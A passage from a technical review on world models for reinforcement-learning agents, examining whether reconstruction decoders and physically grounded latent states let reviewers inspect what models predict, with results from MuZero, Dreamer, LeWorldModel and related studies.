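To see whether this improved the models, Lu and colleagues trained new players only on images generated by the frozen world models, then tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. With the ball term, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3 and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND. Two other models also improved, but STORM, whose main fault was a poor response to actions, stayed at −21. The researchers used the same kind of score to choose the ball term's weight for each model, which probably overstates the gains a little. In their DreamerV3 example, the ball stays visible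 and bounces off the paddle.

Reweighting requires somebody to name the important objects beforehand, so a reviewer who sees a sharp ball can't conclude that the model would have drawn an unlisted object just as well. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids the list by covering parts of the image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. It gives a high weight to pixels that affect the action and a low weight to the rest. This helps to reproduce the controller's behaviour, but if a robot ignored the vase, the vase would get a low weight, even though a picture of it would be most useful in that case.

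Masks can also remove the rest of the image from the reconstruction target. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) trains Dreamer to reconstruct only the robot and the objects relevant to its task, against a blank background. The encoder still receives the full image, but the reconstruction loss does not require the latent state to keep anything outside the mask. If the segmentation model misses a relevant object, the loss trains the decoder to draw blank background in its place, and the latent state may lose the object. To reduce this risk, a second decoder predicts the mask, and training ignores the colour error at pixels that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model does not. The gradient from the second decoder does not reach the latent state.

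*TaskSense* (2026) goes further by filtering the image before it reaches the encoder, so no probe or decoder could recover what the filter removed. In both designs, an empty background in the decoded picture results from the training target and does not mean the model predicts a clear floor.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Another option is to reconstruct the output of a pretrained vision network. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, pass each image through a frozen DINOv2, combine the result with measurements of the robot's own joints and gripper to form an embedding $e_t$, and compress it into a smaller latent state $z_t$. A linear decoder then has to recover the embedding:

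$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert D(z_t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

A small object with a distinctive meaning can change these features more than a slight shift in brightness does, so the loss depends less directly on area. The term also keeps the latent states from collapsing. When Fu and colleagues removed it on a task where a robot lifts an object, planning success and picture quality both fell sharply, while the error in predicting the next latent state was misleadingly low.

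People can't read features or latent states directly, so Fu and colleagues train a second decoder to turn features into images. It is used only for visualisation and is kept separate from the training of the world model. The image a reviewer sees therefore depends on two steps, and either can lose detail. The compressed model had higher image error than some alternatives in visually complex tasks such as Push-T.

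How much DINOv2 itself discards is open to dispute. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a well-trained decoder can turn DINOv2's frozen features into images at least as good as those from a standard image compressor. But the paper's main measure compares the statistics of many decoded images with those of many real ones, so a decoder can score well by inventing plausible detail. *DecQ* (2026) shows side-by-side examples in which such a decoder gets background colours, lettering and fine textures wrong. These errors would matter for a warning label or a status light. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) also reports that feature losses can miss fine-grained information needed for control, though this comes from researchers' early experience with them rather than a controlled test.

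### MuZero with a decoder

MuZero is a good test of what reconstruction adds, because its ordinary loss contains nothing about observations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it on five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 by 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mu} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^d\left(x_{t+k},\, \hat{x}^{(k)}_{t+k}\right) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell^c\left(z_{t+k},\, \hat{z}^{(k)}_{t+k}\right)$$

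$\mathcal{L}_{\mu}$ is MuZero's usual loss for rewards, values and policies. The second term trains the decoder to reconstruct observations from the current state and five predicted ones, and the third brings each predicted state closer to the encoding of the actual observation. For the board games, $\lambda_d$ was 1 and $\lambda_c$ was 0. For Atari, Guei and colleagues set $\lambda_c$ to 1 and raised $\lambda_d$ to 25 to make the decoder learn the more complex images. They also limited the size of the decoder's gradients because its loss sometimes jumped. The Atari encoder received the last eight frames, but the decoder had to produce only one.

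For each game, they trained a second model with $\lambda_d = 0$ and everything else the same. Board-game strength is measured in Elo points over 200 games against the model without a decoder, whose rating is fixed at 1,000. The Atari figures are average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
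| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An advantage of 89 Elo points corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but it is well within the variation among the Go models that Guei and colleagues trained with different decoder weights. With $\lambda_c = 0$, weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave ratings of 1,131, 919, 1,089 and 947. Nothing about the decoder explains why ratings would fall, rise and fall again as the weight increases, so most of this variation is probably between training runs. Breakout scores also varied without a clear trend, from 331 to 384. The results fit the researchers' conclusion that the decoder had no significant overall effect on play, but a modest gain or loss could easily have gone undetected.

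The quality of the decoded images varied much more between games than the scores did. In positions from late in training, the decoder placed the stones in Go accurately. In Atari, the outlines mostly matched, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Object size partly explains this difference. A Go stone fills one of 81 points on a plain board, or 1.2% of it, while a four-pixel ball fills 0.04% of a frame that also contains bricks, a paddle and a score.

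The decoder weight also affected the pictures. In Breakout they were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and substantially better at 25 and above. In Go they were clear at every weight, though below 1 some stones were misplaced in a *ko*, a situation in which the rules forbid immediately recapturing a stone.

The decoded pictures get much worse outside the agent's usual play, where MuZero's value predictions also get worse. Guei and colleagues gave the finished models positions from the beginning of training, which no longer came up in the models' own play. In the resulting pictures, blurry stones appeared where there were none, and bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball faded or vanished.

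Images decoded after 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps also got worse as the number of steps grew. Board game images stayed clear for the first few steps and were blurry by step 20, while in Atari, errors in small moving objects appeared sooner. Predicted Atari states were close to the actual course of the game at five steps, the longest rollout used in training, but not over much longer rollouts.

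In one Gomoku search tree, the decoder drew legal positions clearly and blurred impossible ones, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point, so the blur was a useful warning. One branch continued after Black had already won and gave White five in a row as well. The predicted value still correctly favoured Black, but someone looking only at the decoded picture could easily have misjudged who had won.

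### A competent player with no ball in the picture

The Breakout model scored 359 points on average, which would be very hard without following the ball. MuZero's search and policy receive information about the screen only through the latent state. If the encoder gave every ball position the same vector, MuZero could not move the paddle in response to the ball. The latent state must therefore contain some information about the ball, even though the decoder doesn't draw it.

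The latent state may contain the ball's position in a form that the policy and value heads can use but the decoder never learned to extract, because drawing the ball would have lowered its loss so little. Or it may contain only what is needed to choose an action, such as "move left", but not the ball's position. A probe trained to predict the ball's coordinates from the frozen latent states could distinguish these cases. It would succeed in the first case and do poorly in the second, where no decoder could draw the ball accurately either.

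An agent can play well even when some of its predicted states are wrong. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging values over several predicted states reduced the error, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. MuZero's search relies on such averages. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for Dreamer-type agents. Because these agents' world models keep learning from new experience, the models may only need to be right about situations close to what the agent is currently doing. When the researchers froze the world models partway through training, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so this is at most part of the explanation.

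So if a ball or vase is missing from a decoded picture, a reviewer can't conclude that the agent is ignoring it or that the model predicts its absence. The masked error that Lu and colleagues use for training would also make a good test. Measuring it on the vase's pixels in held-out frames would show whether the decoder can draw the vase at all.

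## Does training with a reconstruction loss make the agent worse?

Guei and colleagues found no clear change in MuZero's play when they added a decoder. Among other agents, some have performed much worse with a reconstruction loss and others much better. The table lists four experiments in which researchers trained a world model with and without this loss.

| World model | Task and measure | With the loss | Without it | Sample |
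|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Push-T, success rate | 86.0 ± 7.5% | 96.0 ± 2.8% | 50 test cases, three training runs for the model without the loss |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter, game score | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 3.2 ± 1.2% | Seven runs for the main results |
| LS-MBPO | LIBERO Long, success rate | 71.2% | Lower, shown only in a chart | 50 episodes per task, no spread |
| MuZero | Five games and control tasks | About the same | About the same | Ten runs per task without the loss, results in charts |

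### How strong the evidence is

The only sign of harm comes from LeWorldModel, and it is weak. Maes and colleagues obtained the 96.0% by training the model three times and testing each trained model on the same 50 cases. If they did the same for the version with reconstruction, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.15 to 0.2, depending on how they calculated the spread. A gap at least this large would appear in roughly one comparison in six even if the loss had no effect.

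Seemingly minor settings mattered just as much. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. When Maes and colleagues raised the dropout rate in the dynamics model from 10% to 20%, success fell to 85.3%, and when they turned dropout off, it fell to 78%. They report only one result with reconstruction, using the settings that worked best without it. Retuning those settings for reconstruction might close the gap between the two.

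The evidence from Crafter is much stronger. The Crafter score combines the success rates $s_i$, in per cent, for 22 achievements such as collecting a diamond:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

The score uses a logarithm, so raising a success rate from 0 to 1% adds more to it than raising one from 90% to 100%. *Dreamer-CDP* tests several ways of training Dreamer without reconstruction, each with a million steps of play. Its figures for DreamerV3 with reconstruction and for DreamerPro come from earlier publications.

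| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| DreamerV3 without reconstruction | 3.2 ± 1.2% | |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, with no gradient from the reward head | 12.7 ± 1.6% | |
| Dreamer-CDP without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ | 6.3 ± 1.9% | |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5% | |

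Dreamer-CDP replaces reconstruction with a prediction in latent space. One network turns each frame $x_t$ into an embedding $u_t$, a vector that depends on that frame alone. Another predicts the next embedding from the model's memory of earlier steps. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDP}} = -\cos\left(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\, \hat{u}_{t+1}\right)$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation. The target therefore cannot move towards the prediction to make the task easier. The predictor also learns faster than the encoder, which helps to prevent collapse.

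Instead of using a reconstruction loss, MuDreamer predicts values and the action that led to the current state. DreamerPro assigns images to clusters and predicts the cluster of each frame and of an altered copy. Both scored well below Dreamer.

The difference in score between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 has a p-value of 0.10, so the experiment shows neither an improvement nor that the two agents are equally good. Dreamer-CDP's total reward was lower, and if DreamerV3's reward figure also comes from seven runs, a t-test on that difference gives a p-value of about 0.04. Crafter's reward mostly counts the achievements an agent unlocks in an episode, while the score gives more weight to rare ones. Dreamer-CDP therefore probably unlocked fewer achievements per episode but reached some of the rare ones more often.

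Reconstruction also helped in a robot experiment. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. They then train a small second policy to correct those actions, using rollouts from a world model similar to LeWorldModel. This method, LS-MBPO, raised the success rate on the LIBERO Long tasks from 52.0% to 71.2%. The gain was smaller when they removed image reconstruction from the world model's training.

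The size of the difference is hard to judge without figures or a spread. With 50 test episodes for each of the ten tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five or six percentage points. The loss also differs from Dreamer's because Tang and colleagues decode every predicted state along a rollout, so reconstruction trains the dynamics model over many steps as well as the encoder. Training over many steps matters a great deal in this system, since a version that kept reconstruction but learned to predict only one step ahead reached 61.4%.

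Training MuZero to predict future observations barely changed its final performance in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, the MuZero study that covers the most tasks. Two of its five tasks, Sokoban and a small version of Ms. Pacman, have images as observations. The other three are control tasks whose observations are lists of numbers describing a simulated body. Some tasks had little room for improvement. For example, ordinary MuZero already solved 97% of Sokoban puzzles. With the added loss, MuZero started improving sooner on every task except one, in which a humanoid has to stand up.

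The reconstruction loss did help one variant of MuZero, which used search to produce training targets but chose its actions directly from the policy. On Acrobot, where the agent earns reward only when a double pendulum is nearly upright, this variant earned reward only when trained with the reconstruction loss.

### What good performance requires

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, provide a way to compare these losses. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, $z = \phi(h)$ the latent state, and $Q^*(h,a)$ the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. A prime marks the next step, and $o'$ is the next observation. They define three conditions, from weakest to strongest:

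| Condition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Sufficient for values | If $\phi(h_1)=\phi(h_2)$, then $Q^*(h_1,a)=Q^*(h_2,a)$ for every action |
| Self-predictive | $\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a]$ and $P(z'\mid h,a)=P(z'\mid z,a)$ |
| Observation-predictive | $\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a]$ and $P(o'\mid h,a)=P(o'\mid z,a)$ |

The equations mean that once $z$ is known, the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction. An observation-predictive encoder must also be able to update $z$ from the previous latent state, the action and the new observation. Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive encoder is self-predictive and every self-predictive encoder is sufficient for values, but neither converse holds.

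Predicting the next latent state is not enough by itself, because it allows representation collapse. Predicting rewards as well rules out total collapse whenever rewards vary. Ni and colleagues show that learning correct values works too, since the expected reward then follows from the latent states:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a] = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a')\right]$$

All three conditions allow optimal play, but they require the latent state to keep different information. For the robot that earns reward for reaching a door, its own position determines both the reward and its next position, so a latent state that records only this position is self-predictive. An observation-predictive state must also record whether the vase is broken, for as long as the next camera image would show the difference. A loss like Dreamer-CDP's can therefore restore an agent's performance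 without making the vase's condition decodable.

*Planning in 8 Tokens*, which introduces a compact image encoder for planning, shows that planning may require very little information. If every observation has exactly one best action, the smallest latent state that supports optimal planning contains only as much information as that action. An encoder that outputs only the best action would therefore be enough, but no decoder could reconstruct the scene from its output.

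Since even the weakest condition allows optimal play, a perfectly trained agent does not need reconstruction. A reconstruction loss can improve performance only by making learning easier when data and computing are limited, and it can harm performance by using up limited capacity. In linear models, predicting the next latent state is more useful than reconstruction when added to a value loss, but reconstruction gives more useful features when it is the only loss. The Crafter results fit the finding about adding latent prediction to a value loss, since Dreamer-CDP's score fell when the reward head no longer helped to shape the latent state.

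Results are less predictable in real networks. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added latent self-prediction to an agent that learns without planning, which was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that self-prediction helps the agent retain information when rewards provide little.

### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues propose that planning and policy learning need different latent states. They suggest that planning benefits from a compact state without unnecessary visual detail, while a policy may benefit from richer information. The claim about planning has a plausible mechanism in LeWorldModel, whose planner compares all 192 latent numbers with those of the goal image. Any detail that reconstruction adds can therefore change the distance between them, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

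The other results don't fit a general rule that reconstruction harms planning and helps policy learning. MuZero plans by search, and reconstruction did not noticeably harm it. Fu and colleagues' robot planner did much worse without its loss for reconstructing image features. Dreamer-CDP learns a policy and achieved a good score without reconstruction. A direct test would train one world model with and without the loss and use both versions for planning and for policy learning, which none of the four experiments did.

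Distracting backgrounds are another possible cause, since large features contribute more to pixel error. According to *Dreamer-CDP*, MuDreamer, which has no reconstruction loss, performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari games and standard control tasks, and better when the background was natural video. This supports the explanation for scenes with distracting backgrounds. But such backgrounds don't explain why LeWorldModel did worse with reconstruction on Push-T, where the scene is plain, or why reconstruction helped on LIBERO, where the scenes are more complex.

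Sparse rewards explain more of the results, because an agent that rarely earns reward gets little guidance about what to keep in its latent state, and reconstruction provides guidance at every step. This fits Crafter and the Acrobot variant of MuZero. It cannot explain the LIBERO result directly, because Tang and colleagues train their encoder without rewards. However, they later train a detector to recognise success from the latent state, and the policy's reward comes from this detector. If the encoder has discarded information about whether an object is in the right place, the policy will learn from wrong rewards. Comparing the detector's accuracy with and without reconstruction would test this.

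The results are best explained by which losses remain when the reconstruction loss is removed. Without it, Dreamer still learns to predict rewards, the ends of episodes and its own compressed states, but this was far from enough in Crafter. Adding a different prediction target to the same model raised the score from 3.2% to 16.2%. LeWorldModel already has such a target, as well as SIGReg to keep the latent states varied, so reconstruction had less to add. MuZero gets dense training targets from its search. A claim that reconstruction helps or harms world models therefore means little unless it specifies the other losses.

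Training with a reconstruction loss does not consistently make the agent worse, and the one apparent drop of ten points may be partly due to chance or poor tuning. This is moderately good news for anyone who wants readable plans. But other losses can replace reconstruction in helping the agent perform well, which removes developers' usual reason for keeping it.

### Training the encoder and decoder first

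A developer can also separate the two aims by training in two stages. The developer first trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct images, then freezes them and trains a dynamics model to predict the encoder's output, often called codes or tokens. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, describe this as the usual approach in video world models, including Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3. IRIS also learns its tokens by reconstruction.

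This arrangement helps oversight because the dynamics model's loss cannot remove anything from the codes, and the developer can check what the decoder shows before training the dynamics model. The drawback is that a reconstruction loss alone does not reward the encoder for producing codes that are easy to predict.

Scardecchia and Yang trained encoders on artificial observations of 102 numbers. Two of the numbers form a signal, and the agent's action fully determines how it changes. The other 100 are fresh random noise at every step. An encoder trained only on reconstruction treats all 102 alike. It captured the signal reliably only when the code was almost as large as the observation, and its codes were as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only to recognise the correct next code kept the signal and discarded nearly all the noise.

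With both losses and a code of 100 numbers, reconstruction was almost as good as before, and the error in predicting the next code was nearly 50 times lower. Because random noise can't be predicted, the encoder presumably kept the noise but used most of the code's variance for the signal. This suggests that a latent state can keep unpredictable detail for the decoder while making the predictable part prominent for the dynamics model.

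The researchers then adapted FLUX.1, an existing image autoencoder, to robot videos. When they added a loss for predicting the next code and trained until reconstruction was equally good, the world model's errors in decoded pictures fell by 3% on familiar robot set-ups and 14% on new ones. But this took about 35 times as many training updates. The two encoders may still differ in which small objects they keep, since these hardly affect average reconstruction quality.

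To make training less demanding, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame as a second input, so the code has to contain only what that frame does not show. The next table compares encoders trained for 80,000 updates each. Picture error is the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three runs, shown with standard errors.

| Training of the encoder and decoder | Picture error, familiar set-ups | Picture error, new set-ups | Error in the next code |
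|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 14.34 ± 0.16 | 36.15 ± 0.98 | 0.232 ± 0.008 |
| Reconstruction, decoder also receives an earlier frame | 14.00 ± 0.14 | 31.45 ± 0.56 | 0.212 ± 0.008 |
| Reconstruction and code prediction, decoder also receives an earlier frame | 14.28 ± 0.18 | 27.54 ± 0.67 | 0.046 ± 0.001 |

The codes became much easier to predict, and the picture error on new set-ups fell by 24%. About half of that reduction came from the decoder's extra input alone. On familiar set-ups the squared error hardly changed, but LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, fell from 0.194 to 0.169.

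During a rollout, the decoder receives the first real frame, in which the vase is intact. If the predicted code contains too little information about the vase, the decoder can copy the intact vase from that frame into every later picture. Scardecchia and Yang found that the decoder relied more on the earlier frame as they gave code prediction more weight. To check for copying, a reviewer could decode the same predicted code with two earlier frames, one showing the vase intact and the other showing it broken. If the vase in the output changes with the frame, the picture doesn't show what the model predicted.

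### What decoding costs

A reconstruction loss requires running and training a decoder at every training step. *Dreamer-CDP* expects that removing the decoder would reduce computation in complex environments, but does not measure this. The extra computation need not be prohibitive. Tang and colleagues trained the world model for LS-MBPO, including its decoder, in 12 hours on four RTX 5090 graphics cards, then trained the policy in an hour and a half on one. VLA-MBPO, a rival method that generates images during its rollouts, took 18 hours and 12 hours for the same two stages on four larger H100 cards, and reached 64.4% on LIBERO Long, compared with 71.2% for LS-MBPO. The methods also differ in other ways, since VLA-MBPO retrains the whole robot policy.

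The decoder in LS-MBPO is unnecessary once training ends, because the rollouts stay in latent space. Tang and colleagues also tried decoding the predicted states and giving the images to the pretrained policy, so it could choose new actions partway through a rollout. This worked less well than correcting the policy's original actions, and they think errors in the decoded images partly caused this.

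Planning time depends mainly on the size of the latent state and the number of plans the agent considers. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses about 200 times as many tokens per frame. Neither model needs to decode its latent states to plan, so decoding does not explain why DINO-WM is slower.

*Planning in 8 Tokens* reports how long rollouts and decoding each take in a robot navigation task. The planner rolls out 80 possible routes three times each, over eight steps, which takes 1,920 predictions. It then decodes the 240 final states to compare them with an image of the goal.

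| Representation of each frame | Rollouts | Decoding 240 final states |
|---|---|---|
| 784 tokens | 177.05 s | 0.65 s |
| 16 tokens | 1.34 s | 3.87 s |

Decoding takes almost none of the planning time with the larger representation but about three quarters of it with the smaller one, partly because the decoder has to generate an image from at most 256 bits. Most of the fine detail in that image must come from what the decoder has learned about typical scenes, so a faster planner may also give a reviewer less trustworthy pictures. A planner that compares latent states directly doesn't need to decode images.

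A person who inspects only the chosen plan needs far fewer decoded images than a planner that decodes every candidate. At the same rate, decoding all eight steps of one route would take about 0.13 seconds with 16 tokens and 0.02 seconds with 784. The difference is even larger for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, its planner can try 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, with five predicted states per sequence, for a total of 45,000 states, while the chosen plan contains only five. Showing a reviewer the 30 best sequences from the last round would take only 150 images.

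The computation needed for inspection is therefore a poor reason to build an agent without a decoder. The drawbacks of a decoder arise in training, which takes more computation and may produce an agent that performs worse.

### Which large world models keep a decoder

Most large models that generate video have a decoder because they are built to produce images. Scardecchia and Yang list Dreamer 4, Google DeepMind's Genie, Decart's Oasis and NVIDIA's Cosmos among the models that predict in the latent space of an autoencoder trained for reconstruction. A few others, including DIAMOND, generate pixels directly and need no separate decoder. The robot planner V-JEPA 2 is the best-known large model that predicts latent states without reconstructing images.

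*From Generation to Simulation* classifies 163 world-model papers published up to June 2026. It counts 63 diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, and 37 autoregressive models, which generate one piece after another. Another 29 use latent dynamics, the family that includes Dreamer, and only five use a JEPA. The remaining 29 represent the world in three dimensions or as occupied space. These figures overstate how common decoders are, because the survey focuses on models that generate observations and excludes work on representation learning without actions.

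They also don't answer the question for the largest systems. According to the survey, companies have described some of these, including DeepMind's Genie 2 and Genie 3, only in technical reports or blog posts. People can watch the video Genie 3 produces, but that alone doesn't show whether it predicts latent states and decodes them.

Developers of video models have practical reasons to keep generating images. People want to explore the generated worlds, pretrained robot policies take images as input, and a vision-language model can judge from the images whether a simulated task succeeded. These reasons don't apply to an agent that plans on latent states, so its developer may have to add a decoder solely for oversight. Even with images, a reviewer still has to work out where objects are and how fast they move. Of the 163 papers in the survey, only six describe a model that lets users query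 the states of objects or physical parameters while it runs.

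## Can latent states be tied to named physical variables?

If the latent state gave positions and speeds directly, a reviewer would not need to measure them from pictures. Grounding is meant to make this possible by training the latent state to match labels, which may come from a simulator, an imprecise sensor, the robot's joints or a depth camera. The source of the labels strongly affects what a reviewer can later read from the latent state.

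### A definition, tried on a cart

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call a world model physically interpretable if it meets two conditions. There must be a map $v$ that translates the latent state into the physical state, meaning the smallest set of variables that fully describes how the environment behaves. Translation must also agree with prediction. With the action $a$ included, every latent state $z$ must satisfy

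$$v(f(z,a)) = f_{\text{phys}}(v(z),a)$$

where $f$ is the dynamics model and $f_{\text{phys}}$ is the true physics. Predicting in latent space and then translating has to give the same answer as translating first and then applying the physics.

Take a cart that rolls at a constant speed $s$, so that its position $p$ grows by $0.1s$ every tenth of a second. Suppose training happened to produce the latent state $(p+s,\ p-s)$. Then $v$ recovers the position as half the sum of the two numbers and the speed as half their difference, and a correct dynamics model adds $0.05(z_1-z_2)$ to both. For a cart at 2 metres moving at 1 metre per second, the two routes are

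$$(3,\,1)\xrightarrow{\ f\ }(3.1,\,1.1)\xrightarrow{\ v\ }(2.1,\,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (3,\,1)\xrightarrow{\ v\ }(2,\,1)\xrightarrow{\ f_{\text{phys}}\ }(2.1,\,1)$$

They agree, so this model passes. If the dynamics model had learned 0.04 instead of 0.05, $v$ would still decode the present state perfectly, but the predicted position would fall another 2 centimetres short at each step, for a total of 60 centimetres after 30 steps.

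Without the first condition, the equation is a weak test. A map that translates every latent state as "cart at rest at position 0" satisfies it, because a cart at rest stays where it is. A model that meets both conditions is faithful, but it may still be unreadable in practice, since the definition only requires that $v$ exist, and $v$ could be a complicated function that nobody has found. Grounding avoids this problem by choosing $v$ during training. Developers either reserve certain latent numbers for certain variables or train a small head to compute the variables from the latent state.

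### Exact, partial and approximate labels

With an exact label $y$ for each frame, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda\lVert v(z) - y\rVert^2$$

The gradient pushes apart the latent states of situations with different labels, much as a reconstruction loss pushes apart those of situations that look different. But here an object's influence doesn't depend on its size in the image, so the coordinates of a four-pixel ball count as much as those of a truck.

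Exact labels are rare outside simulators, so Peper and colleagues recommend using whatever is available. They tested this on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently. Labelling only positions and angles, and estimating speeds from successive positions, improved predictions of the physical state at every horizon they tried. For a label that gives only a range, such as "between 2 and 3 metres", they suggest adding a smoothness penalty:

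$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \lVert p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\rVert^2$$

This penalty is zero for motion at constant speed, so it favours the smoothest path through the permitted ranges. It also penalises real jolts, so it could blur the moment when a robot hits something.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) tested approximate labels more thoroughly in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*. At their highest noise level, they shifted each true value at random by up to 5% of the variable's range, drew 50 samples from an interval around the shifted value, and trained on their average. On a 4-metre track, the label could be off by about 20 centimetres.

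Mao and colleagues describe this as weaker supervision than ordinary noisy labels, but their loss uses only the average, so the network in effect learns from one noisy value per variable. The random shifts also go in both directions and largely cancel out over many frames. A position sensor that always reads too far east would be a harder test, because the model would learn the same error.

### One encoder or two

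The study compares two designs. In the intrinsic design, a single encoder produces a latent state with a physical part $z_p$ and a visual part $z_v$. In its continuous version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\lVert z_p - \hat\mu\rVert^2 + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average of the label samples and the last term keeps $z_v$ close to a bell curve. The same encoder has to preserve visual detail for the decoder and ignore it when estimating the physical variables.

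In the extrinsic design, Mao and colleagues first train an autoencoder on images alone and freeze it, then train a second encoder to turn its latent states into physical variables. The labels never affect the first encoder, so the second is much like a post-hoc probe. Both designs also have a discrete version, which represents each image using only entries from a list of 512 codes.

In all four versions, the dynamics model is a set of known equations with a few unknown constants. For DonkeyCar, a simulated racing car, the heading changes at each time step $\tau$ by

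$$\Delta\theta = \frac{s}{L}\tan(\alpha)\,\tau$$

where $s$ is the speed, $\alpha$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles, which training has to find. The model takes two successive physical states as input so that it can work out speeds.

Mao and colleagues trained on 60,000 trajectories per environment and measured errors over 30 predicted steps. On DonkeyCar, the discrete extrinsic version had the lowest and steadiest error, though the continuous intrinsic version came close and sometimes did better. All four versions beat sequence models that had neither labels nor equations. Two rival methods that worked on the labelled latent states but had to learn the dynamics themselves also did clearly worse, so the equations, rather than the labels alone, probably account for much of the advantage.

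Training also recovered the constants in CartPole and Lunar Lander with small errors, which Mao and colleagues take as direct evidence that the latent states are physically grounded. The CartPole evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unknown constants include the pole's mass, the cart's mass and the applied force, and doubling all three leaves every motion unchanged. The data can determine only their ratios, so the correct absolute values probably depend partly on the values training started from.

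Another test fed reconstructed images to each system's usual controller. The table shows how often the controller chose the correct action in CartPole and Lunar Lander, and the size of its error in DonkeyCar. In each cell, the first figure is for exact labels and the second is for the noisiest labels.

| Design | CartPole | Lunar Lander | DonkeyCar (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, continuous | 98.0% → 94.0% | 93.0% → 87.1% | 0.12 → 0.15 |
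| Intrinsic, discrete | 95.0% → 87.2% | 85.5% → 78.3% | 0.21 → 0.32 |
| Extrinsic, continuous | 95.5% → 88.0% | 86.2% → 80.0% | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Extrinsic, discrete | 97.2% → 92.5% | 91.5% → 84.5% | 0.15 → 0.19 |

Mao and colleagues call the harm to the controller minimal. That is fair for CartPole with good labels, but in Lunar Lander the controller chose the wrong action at least one time in eight with the noisiest labels. They did not test a model trained without labels, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from grounding itself.

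For a kitchen robot, the equations are a bigger obstacle than the noise, because nobody can write a short formula for everything the robot might touch. An object that the equations leave out, such as a vase, gets no label.

### Labels from the robot's own sensors

Robots measure their joints continuously, so labels for their own bodies are nearly free. PSG-JEPA, the model from *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, adds two heads to LeWorldModel during training. One predicts the robot's state $s_t$, including its joint angles and the pose of its gripper, from a single latent state. The other takes two latent states up to three steps apart and predicts how far the joints turned in between:

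$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} + 0.1\left(\lVert H_s(z_t) - s_t\rVert^2 + \lVert H_\Delta(z_t, z_{t+k}) - (q_{t+k}-q_t)\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $q$ stands for the joint angles, and training averages both terms over time steps and values of $k$. The second head predicts the change in joint angles instead of the actions because several action sequences can lead to the same pose.

The researchers removed each head in turn and measured how well linear probes could read the robot's state on the cube task and how often a small planner reached its goal there after five passes through its training data.

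| Heads used in training | Mean probe $r$, robot state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| None (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| Single-state head | 0.93 | 81.3 ± 2.4% |
| Two-state head | 0.69 | 93.3 ± 1.2% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0 ± 0.7% |

One head made the robot's state readable and the other improved planning, with little overlap between the two effects. A developer who cared only about success on this task could drop the first head with almost no loss in performance, so better performance won't always give developers a reason to make latent states readable. On the LIBERO-Goal robot tasks, both heads seemed to help. Success rose from 77.7% to about 80% with either one and to 85.3% with both, though the results varied by several points between runs. On a real two-armed robot, the full model raised average success on three tasks from 60.0% to 79.3%.

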